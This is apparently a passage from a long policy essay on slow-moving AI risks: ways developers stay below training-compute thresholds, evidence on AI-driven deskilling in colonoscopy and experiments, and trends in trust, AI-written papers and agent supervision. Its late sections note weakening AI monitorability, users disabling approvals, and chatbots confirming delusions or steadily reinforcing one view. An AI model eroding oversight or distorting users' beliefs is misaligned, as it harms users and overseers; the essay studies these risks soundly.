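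A developer could get a more capable model without crossing a training-compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. None of the laws the paper compares attaches duties to the compute used for answering questions. A developer might also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or split training among places that report separately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no regime had an independent technical way to rule these out, or even to check that a reported total was accurate.

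Some of these routes are harder to use in California, because SB 53 counts later training together with the original run. They would matter more under a limit on pretraining alone, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They predicted unseen data about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability scale and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Anthropic has warned that a pretraining limit would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning.

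There appears to be no publicly documented case of a company trimming a training run to stay below a legal compute threshold, but powerful models do fall below one. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, says the figure includes later training. A reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

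McCandlish's explanation was better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which it expects to affect its own models more than most. That is hard to reconcile with an attempt to escape regulation, but better algorithms weaken the rule in much the same way as evasion would. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a fixed threshold would stop covering it even if no one tried to evade the rule.

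There are too few models for a count of those just below a compute threshold to be likely to show whether companies avoid the thresholds on purpose. Rijo cites Epoch AI, a research group, which counted only 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP as of June 2025, and far fewer above 10²⁶. If a smooth curve predicted two models just below a threshold, chance alone would put four or more there about 14% of the time. Companies also tend to keep secret how much compute they use, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that avoidance is rare.

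### Making it harder to stay below

The simplest defence is to add up small amounts over a set period, as US banks already do when they know that one person has made several cash transactions in a day. This limits how fast someone can do harm in small steps, but not the total harm. A rule against losing 8 points of skill in any year would, ignoring noise, allow a loss of 7 points every year. Counting from a fixed starting point limits the total, but harmless changes add up too, and eventually someone has to decide whether to reset the count.

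Other rules target splitting directly. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the $500 million test by moving its models into a subsidiary. An advantage of such rules is that nobody has to prove the company's intent. Structuring laws do depend on intent, and US tax investigators used them to seize money from people with cash businesses. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reported that the owners had obtained the money legally in 91% of the sampled cases it could assess. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

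A legislature can also reduce the reward for staying just below a threshold by replacing a single threshold with several. If crossing a single threshold costs a company $10 million in new duties, a company slightly above it has a strong reason to cut back. If ten thresholds add $1 million each, dropping below one saves only a tenth as much. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, some of which use this approach. Two of them would require licensing or monitoring above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁷. A stricter one would regulate from 10²² and prohibit from 10²⁴, with a separate ban on post-training above 10²³, which would make it harder to build up an existing model in later stages. However, having more thresholds means more paperwork and more potential disputes.

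Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that go further by setting baseline standards for all AI companies. Every AI company would then have some duties, whatever its size, though any extra duties for powerful models would still need a threshold.

Random checks do more against slicing, at least in theory. Suppose the earlier defender, whose response costs c, responds to each slice with a probability equal to the slice's size divided by c. A challenger who takes c all at once is certain to meet a response. If he takes it in ten equal slices, he has a 10% chance of meeting one each time and a 35% chance of escaping all ten. Thinner slices never raise his chance of escape above 37%, and if he takes a total of 3c, it is at most 5%. Financial auditors use a similar method, monetary-unit sampling,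 which gives every dollar the same chance of selection, so splitting an invoice does little to hide it.

The defender must sometimes spend more on a response than the slice was worth. Schelling recommended this unreasonable behaviour, but officials may find it hard to justify when the offender has taken very little. Unannounced checks also need reliable measurements. Random inspections of a Chinese city's figures would not have helped much if the inspectors relied on the city's own monitors, and an auditor of training compute would need access to the developer's records and some way to test them.

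### What a clear line is good for

Random responses give up some of the benefits of a clear line. Schelling pointed out that a ban on all poison gas is simple, whereas permission for some gas raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. A vague rule can also invite slicing, as when the child at the water's edge exploited the vagueness of "in the water". When everyone can see the line, people may respond to a single crossing instead of arguing about whether it mattered.

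*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an objective measure that lets governments intervene early, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a compute threshold spares smaller training runs the burden of regulation. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, whereas testing for dangerous abilities requires a model to test. These are good reasons for a government with few staff to keep a compute threshold as its starting point.

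A threshold for AI models has to change as training methods improve if it is to stay useful. The European Commission can update the EU's threshold without new legislation. California's legislators, by contrast, removed the Attorney General's power to adjust one of SB 53's definitions when they narrowed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They did foresee the problem. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces their finding that models behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk and need additional legislation.

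A compute line also lacks the main advantage of Schelling's example, because outsiders cannot see when someone crosses it. Soldiers know when the enemy has used gas, but the public learned how much compute most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used only because the company chose to disclose it. If developers had to report even totals well below the legal line, and regulators audited them at random, crossings would be easier to see and researchers would have the data to check whether totals bunch just below the line.

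## Measuring whether routine AI use erodes human skill

Regulators could audit training compute because AI developers already record it. But usually no one records how well people perform without AI, so researchers have to measure it themselves. They have started to, mostly by studying doctors and running short online experiments with volunteers, and their results conflict.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

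Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* applies the first term to experienced doctors who get worse at diagnosing independently, and the second to trainees who never go through the struggle of reaching a diagnosis themselves. Both can come from missed practice. According to *Ontological deskilling*, people who delegate a task lose chances to repeat it and to learn from corrections.

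Deskilling lowers a person's unassisted score, but never-skilling can happen without lowering anyone's. Suppose trainees start at 60 on a test and normally reach 90 after three years. If those who train with AI reach only 75, their scores have still risen, and the 15-point shortfall appears only in a comparison with people who trained without AI.

An average across all staff can hide whether people are losing skill or newcomers never acquired it. In the organisation with the skill index, suppose the original staff score 100, a tenth of them leave each year, and their replacements score 90. The index would fall by one point a year although nobody had lost any skill. Refresher practice for the original staff would not help, because the newcomers need the training they missed. To find this out, the organisation would have to track individuals' scores over time.

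Scores with the tool are a poor guide to either problem. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could buy hints from a simulated AI. The researchers predicted everyone's final speed from their speed in the middle period. The predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 correct placements a minute for people who had used the AI, and too low by an average of 0.15 for everyone else. A manager who judged staff by their assisted work would likewise overrate the unaided skill of those who used AI and underrate that of those who didn't. A single unassisted test is not enough either, because it cannot show whether a low scorer was ever better.

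### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the tool's introduction with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after.

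Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used a different design in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a study of 5,013 examinations at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 past colonoscopies | 6 with over 1,000 past colonoscopies, 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
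| Unassisted test | On AI-free days, while still using AI on other days | After the clinics had removed the AI |
| Measure | Share of examinations that found an adenoma or cancer | Share that found a polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% (experienced), 31.9% (less experienced) |
| Later unassisted rate | 22.4% | 27.2% (experienced), 36.3% (less experienced) |
| Odds ratio, with 95% confidence interval | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

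The odds are the chance of finding something divided by the chance of finding nothing, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds fell.

The fall in the Polish study was large and appeared at all four centres, but the patients changed at almost the same time as the technology. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. After AI was introduced, the patients examined on days without it were younger and more often male than those examined before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought other differences between the patients probably remained. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so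 nobody can check whether busier doctors were hurrying.

The results from the AI days make a change in patients more plausible. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the doctors' skill was unchanged and the unassisted rate fell to 22.4% because the new patients had fewer adenomas, the device would have raised it to about 26.9%, close to the observed 25.3%. But doctors who had become less attentive on every day could have produced the same two rates, so the rates don't show which explanation is correct.

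The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may have become less motivated and less focused without the AI. That would be a change in behaviour more than a loss of ability, but the harm to a patient whose adenoma was missed would be the same.

### What Norway does not rule out

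Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change after removing the AI, but their result for experienced doctors still allows for a substantial loss. These doctors began with a detection rate of 28.3%. The lower end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 0.76, corresponds to a fall to about 23%, and the upper end corresponds to a rise to about 31%. With this many examinations, a real fall of 3 percentage points would have reached statistical significance only about a third of the time.

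The two studies therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. An odds ratio of 0.8, for example, lies inside both intervals. Based on the unadjusted odds ratios, if AI had the same true effect on experienced doctors in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 8% of the time, so the gap is only weak evidence of a real difference.

The Polish and Norwegian results might also be expected to differ because AI helps mainly with small growths. In a trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were nearly all under 10 mm. If doctors who get used to the tool start missing tiny adenomas, the Polish measure would fall, but the Norwegian one excludes anything below 5 mm. This would fit the Polish finding that the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).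 Critics have taken that figure as evidence against deskilling. It is at least evidence that any loss did not extend to the more dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas are rare enough that a moderate change could have gone undetected.

Timing may matter too, since the Polish doctors knew that the AI would be back within days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had to manage without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling could disappear once the tool is gone. But the experienced doctors in their study had gained nothing from the AI, since they found polyps in 26.7% of examinations while using it, so they probably had less reason to depend on it.

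The less experienced Norwegian doctors' rate did rise with AI, from 31.9% to 39.5%. It was 36.3% when they later worked without AI, but the patients in that phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and the improvement over the starting rate almost vanished after adjustment. These doctors were also an average of 17 months into the study by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden some erosion. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few for their individual results to be very informative.

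A longer study supports the more reassuring view. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 matched examinations, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show how much the doctors would have improved without it.

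There is some evidence against never-skilling. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unassisted examinations after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because they had learned to be thorough from frequent alerts.

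Although the study included 6,000 patients, it compared only six doctors, and doctors differ a lot. If these six varied as much as the less experienced doctors in Norway, two groups of three would differ by chance alone by 5 points or more over a third of the time. The result is a good reason to test AI in training properly, but it is too weak to show that using AI in training is safe.

### Experiments with volunteers

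Random assignment solves the problem of changing patients, because the people who get AI and those who do not should be alike on average. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked through a series of problems with a chatbot that had the answers, and others worked without one. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

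| Experiment | Share of final problems solved, after AI | Share solved, never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before introducing the chatbot, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant. In the first and third experiments, people who had used AI were also significantly more likely to skip problems, even though there was no penalty for wrong answers.

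How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about as many as people who never had AI. Participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for hints or explanations may have been more determined to begin with, although the groups had similar scores on the first test.

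In a 2025 study of high-school mathematics, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to an unrestricted chatbot, a tutoring version that guided them, or no chatbot. According to the summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), students with the unrestricted chatbot did better during practice than students who never had one, but worse once it was taken away. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm. The study is stronger evidence that the design of the tool matters, because students did not choose which version they got.

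In a 2026 trial at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly at diagnosing errors. That weakness is worrying because engineers may have to check code written by AI. But the quiz covered what the participants had just learned, so the trial is closer to measuring never-skilling, or failing to acquire a skill, than the loss of an old one.

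Wu and colleagues also assigned access to AI at random and found milder results. People solved the puzzles faster by the end of the study whether or not they had access to AI. Those with cheap access gained the least speed, but the difference between them and people with no access was not statistically significant. Final accuracy was about the same. People who kept reasoning on their own improved more, and once the researchers accounted for that effort, the number of hints people bought made no clear difference.

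### From fifteen minutes to ten years

Multiplying these results does not give a yearly rate of decline. If every 15-minute session took off another 6 points, a score of 77 would fall to zero in just over three hours. The effect must level off or reverse at some point, but the experiments do not show when, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI.

How much skill people lose over time depends heavily on how fast they recover. Suppose each day of AI use takes 6 points off a person's unassisted score, and a fraction r of the accumulated loss comes back overnight. The end-of-day loss eventually levels off at 6 ÷ r points, where each night's recovery equals the next day's new loss. If 90% comes back each night, the loss levels off at about 7 points. If only 25% comes back, it levels off at 24. A one-session experiment would measure the same 6-point loss in both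 cases.

Part of the short-term effect may also come from irritation at losing the chatbot, or from a lack of warm-up, since the other group had just practised unaided. Neither would necessarily build up over years. A short experiment that finds no harm is not very reassuring either, because an experienced accountant might do well without software after a month of using it but badly after ten years.

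The longer studies have other weaknesses. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and academic staff three times over six months, but let them use AI during the test problems and had no comparison group. According to Lenharo, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found in 2018 that accountants who lost an automated system after more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That system did not use AI. The case shows that workers can lose skills to automation, but not how common this is or how quickly it happens.

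The most worrying long-run data come from schools. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a 2026 working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of records for 26,811 Chinese secondary students. They estimate that taking up AI raised homework scores but lowered scores in closed-book exams, including later entrance exams. If the estimates are right, a school that tracked only homework would have thought its students were improving. But students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who took it up may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

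### Pilots, calculators and older adults

Airline pilots are a natural comparison because they have worked with automation for decades. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes 2014 research by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots had largely kept their manual flying skills but had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues, however, replying to critics of the Polish study, cite a 2016 paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation had diminished pilots' manual skills.

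Both findings can be right, because pilots differ in how often they fly by hand and different skills may fade at different rates. A test of AI users should therefore measure parts of the job separately. For example, programmers might still write correct code at their usual speed but have become much slower at working out why a program fails.

Research on older technologies also provides evidence against skill erosion. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite Benge and Scullin's 2025 analysis of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.

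The calculator studies seriously challenge the assumption that delegating work always weakens a person's skills. But in those studies, teachers brought the calculators into lessons and could still make students learn the method. This is closer to the guided tutor in Bastani's experiment than to a chatbot that gives out answers.

The evidence on older adults is less relevant than its size suggests. People whose memory is failing may give up computers and phones, which would make the remaining users look healthier even if technology had no effect. People can also lose a particular skill while their risk of impairment stays low. In a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, for example, habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, though many of them were presumably in good cognitive health.

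Margondai and colleagues give one reason why generative AI might break the older pattern. Earlier tools mostly stored information or did calculations, whereas generative AI can also compose and reason. They call this a hypothesis, and testing it will take data on people who use these systems for years.

### A study that could detect slow erosion

Such a study would begin by testing participants several times without AI, to establish each person's starting level and get them used to the test. Teams would then receive the AI at different times, in random order, and some would not receive it until the end. In Poland, all four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so the suspension of screening affected all of them just afterwards. Staggered dates would let researchers distinguish a fall in performance caused by AI, which would follow each team's own start date, from one caused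 by an outside event, which would affect every team at once.

The teams still waiting for the AI would be the comparison group. Their results would also show whether taking the test repeatedly affects performance. Trainees would need a separate comparison group.

To work out how many people to recruit, suppose AI lowers unassisted skill by 1 point a year relative to the comparison group. Each person takes a test every quarter, and random noise moves an individual's score by a standard deviation of 10 points. (Averaged over 25 people, this gives the 2 points of noise in the skill index.) People's true trends also differ, with a standard deviation of 2 points a year. For an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is:

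2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10² ÷ S + 2²) ÷ 1²

Here S measures how spread out the tests are in time. It is the sum of the squared distances, in years, of each test from the middle of the study. For quarterly tests over five years, S is about 48.

| Length of study | Tests per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | about 2,600 |
| 2 years | 9 | about 480 |
| 3 years | 13 | about 200 |
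| 5 years | 21 | about 95 |
| 10 years | 41 | about 67 |

The numbers fall steeply at first because a longer study gives the gap more time to grow and allows more tests of each person. Extending the study beyond five years helps little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between people.

These figures are minimums. Members of a team share a manager and a workload, so their scores tend to move together. If each team has ten people and team membership accounts for 5% of the variation in people's trends, the study needs 45% more people. If a quarter of participants also leave before the end, a five-year study would need about 19 teams in each group, or 380 people in all. A large employer or a group of hospitals could run a study of that size.

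Measuring skill from routine work would take far more data than testing it. To detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 27%, researchers would need about 31,000 examinations before and 31,000 after, even if the mix of patients did not change. They could instead test doctors on recorded examinations in which experts had already located the adenomas. This would remove the differences between patients but would not test how well a doctor handles the camera.

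Varying when participants are tested could help explain the difference between Poland and Norway. Each year, some participants could take the test during a normal week of AI use and again after a month without AI. A score that recovers over the month would suggest a lapse of attention, while one that stays low would suggest lost skill. The researchers should also pay for correct answers, since an unpaid test may measure willingness to try as much as ability.

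Keeping the comparison group away from AI for five years would be the hardest part. Staff might use it on their phones, and if the tool helps patients, withholding it could be unethical. The researchers could instead withhold AI from only one task, or give it to everyone and randomly assign some teams to practice regularly without it. The second design would not measure the full effect of AI, but it would show whether practice preserves skill, which may be more useful to an employer who has already decided to keep the tool.

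### When a lost skill matters

People who stop practising one skill may do another part of the job better. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave part of a task to AI can give more attention to other parts, such as inspecting the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation and argue that it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

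When an AI tool is sometimes unavailable, its average effect depends on how often it works. Suppose a doctor found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI, and now finds them in 34% with it and 22% without it. Patients do better on average as long as the AI is working more than half the time. If it works on 95% of days, the average is 33.4%. In the Polish figures, the rates with and without AI were both below the original 28.4%, so if deskilling caused both drops, patients would be worse off on average however reliable the AI was.

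Averages don't show what happens when everyone loses the tool at once. One doctor who is out of practice can ask a colleague for help, but an outage affects every doctor who uses the same system, and the colleagues may be equally out of practice. How quickly people can relearn the skill then matters a great deal. An experienced doctor might need only a few days, but someone who never learned it would need full training, possibly from teachers who have stopped practising it.

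A misleading tool is harder to deal with, because people may not notice that it has failed. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases and the staff catch 80% of those mistakes, so mistakes get through in 0.4% of cases. If the staff become less skilled and catch only 60%, that rate doubles to 0.8%. But if a better model then halves the AI's error rate to 1%, the rate of missed mistakes returns to 0.4% despite the loss of skill.

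AI's rapid improvement is a strong argument for accepting some deskilling, but only if the remaining mistakes are no harder to catch than the old ones. They might well be harder, since a better model may fail mainly on cases that people also find difficult.

Human checking may add little in some tasks. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and today's models are much stronger. If an AI does better alone than with a doctor in charge, preserving doctors' skill just so they can overrule the AI could harm patients. But Sánchez also describes studies in which wrong AI advice misled doctors, including some trained in AI literacy. An employer that relies on staff to catch such mistakes should test them on cases where the AI is known to be wrong.

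Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which children need for algebra even though a machine can do the sums. A child who never learns fractions may be unable to follow later lessons, while an adult who stops doing them by hand has lost little.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Where AI improves detection, practising without it on real patients gives some of them a worse examination so that future patients are safer. Simulations and recorded cases largely avoid this problem, so hospitals should probably use them first.

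## Measuring slow change in trust, information quality and human control

Employers can test their staff's skills, but it is harder to test how much people trust each other, how good their information is, or how much control they keep over AI systems. Researchers have to use surveys, published papers and company records, and these often measure something slightly different from what the researchers want to know.

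### Trust in people and institutions

The longest record of how much Americans trust each other comes from the General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972. It asks whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, report that the share choosing the first answer fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. The Pew Research Center, where they work, asked the same question in 2023–24 and also got 34%. Each survey asks only about the present, so this trend, unlike the belief in moral decline, does not depend on anyone's memory.

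A fall of 12 points in 46 years averages about half a point every two years, the usual gap between recent surveys. If each survey sampled 1,500 people at random, the difference between two surveys would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points from chance alone. Comparing each survey with the one before it would therefore almost never reveal the decline, though comparing 2018 with 1972 does.

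Generative AI cannot have caused that decline, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. The 2023–24 poll began less than eight months later, too soon to show much about AI's effect.

Average trust can also fall without anyone becoming less trusting, because each recent generation has reached adulthood less trusting than the one before. When Pew asked the same 4,451 people about trust in 2020 and 2025, 14% had become more trusting and 11% less trusting. People who stay in a survey panel for five years may not be typical, but the pattern resembles that of the organisation whose skill index fell only because new recruits scored lower than the staff they replaced.

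The level of trust a survey measures depends heavily on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) reports that 55% said most people can be trusted in February 2025 when the alternative was that most people cannot be trusted, compared with 52% in 2018. No wording can show whether people are right to be wary. Someone who stops trusting strangers after several attempted scams may have learned from experience.

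Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that average confidence in 14 American institutions was 27% in June 2026, one point above the record low of 2023. Confidence has fallen in several steep drops since 1979 and has rarely recovered to its previous high. An alarm for sudden change might have detected each drop, but anyone who stopped watching when confidence began to recover would have missed the long decline.

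The average also depends partly on which party holds power. Republicans are now 13 points more confident than Democrats across the institutions Gallup has tracked longest, and 70 points more confident in the presidency. Confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 20% in 2026, but that decline also began before ChatGPT and may be a response to anything these companies do.

Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* reports that, across countries, median confidence in courts, elections, banks and the military is higher than it was 20 years ago, though the United States, Britain and France are exceptions. People in autocracies may not answer honestly, but confidence in courts has risen in democracies too. This is evidence against blaming the American decline on something that spread almost everywhere, such as smartphones, unless Americans were unusually vulnerable to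 it.

### AI-assisted writing in research papers

Some of the best estimates of how much new text AI helps to write come from biomedical research. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), Kobak and colleagues found 379 general-purpose words, such as "delves" and "potential", that had suddenly become more common in abstracts. They attributed the increase to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

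Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied the same list to 1.19 million open-access papers. They extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to estimate how often authors would have used it without AI. By December 2025, for example, they expected 33% of abstracts to contain the word "these", but 50% did. AI must have changed at least the extra 17%. That is too low an estimate, because about a third of the abstracts that AI edited would have contained "these" anyway. Even if every AI-edited abstract contained the word, the share would have to be:

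(0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

Many AI-edited abstracts do not contain "these", so the true share is even higher. The researchers therefore counted papers containing at least one word from a large set. Nearly every AI-edited paper contains at least one of them, so the minimum estimate is close to the true share.

| Share with signs of AI assistance (standard error in points) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
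|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% (2) | 31% (2) | 53% (1) | 68% (2) |
| Main text of papers | 19% (5) | 52% (4) | 77% (2) | 89% (3) |

Earlier studies that used the simple gap put the 2024 share at only 12% to 16%. The choice of method can change the estimate by more than the standard errors suggest. Holzwarth and colleagues also mention two studies that used AI-generated samples to estimate AI's share of the same computer-science abstracts, and one got 18% while the other got 35%.

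In simulations, the new method came within 2 points of the true share. But simulations cannot check how people would be writing now without AI. Authors may have picked up words that are common in AI text, or may be avoiding them. Suppose 60% of papers would have contained at least one marker word without AI, and 95.6% now do. The formula gives an estimate of 89%. If the figure without AI should have been 70%, the estimate drops only to about 85%. The same 10-point error for the single word "these" would cut the estimate from 25% to 12%, so using many words makes the method much less sensitive to such errors. The projection of how people would write without AI still becomes less reliable each year, as the last papers from before ChatGPT get older.

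A paper counts as AI-assisted whether AI polished one paragraph or wrote all of it. Holzwarth and colleagues checked random 255-word passages from December 2025 and found signs of AI in 68% of Discussion passages and 32% of Methods passages.

AI text can become more common without making information worse. The estimated share for 2025 was 85% in South Korea and 28% in the United Kingdom, probably in part because AI helps non-native speakers write in English. If a researcher in Seoul used AI to write a clearer paper, the indicator would rise and the literature would improve. The indicator is also close to its ceiling, so it could stay around 90% while papers got much better or much worse. To track quality, a journal could check a random sample of references every year for papers that do not exist, a known fault of AI-written text.

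### Supervising agents

Data on human control come largely from the companies that sell the AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn this requirement off. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned it off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

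Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that these users have changed how they supervise, stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. That is plausible, and approving every step may provide less control than it seems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" without paying close attention. But approval and interruption rates don't measure how many of the agent's mistakes people catch. Measuring that would require tasks with known mistakes.

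The rise from 20% to 40% is also not a trend over time. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had used the agent very heavily for a few months and may have been more willing to let it run from the start. Anthropic has a short time series on the length of turns. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat, while the median stayed around 45 seconds.

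Monitoring AI agents may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Control over beliefs and decisions

People can also give up control in conversation, by letting a chatbot decide what is true, what is right or what they should do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. These figures measure the potential for harm, since the researchers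 usually could not see what users did afterwards.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for such harm rose, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the rise.

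Who rates conversations, and why, may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 are complaints about basic failures and another 50 are potentially harmful in the sense Sharma and colleagues use. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 750 and the potentially harmful share rises from 5% to 6.7%, although there are still 50 such conversations.

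Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on bad ratings to spot the problem would therefore get little warning, and training a model on good ratings might make the problem worse.

### Harms that single replies don't reveal

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety tests overlook harms that depend on a long history of use. They call this "trajectory neglect". Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant keeps supporting the same interpretation, and the person finds it harder to consider alternatives.

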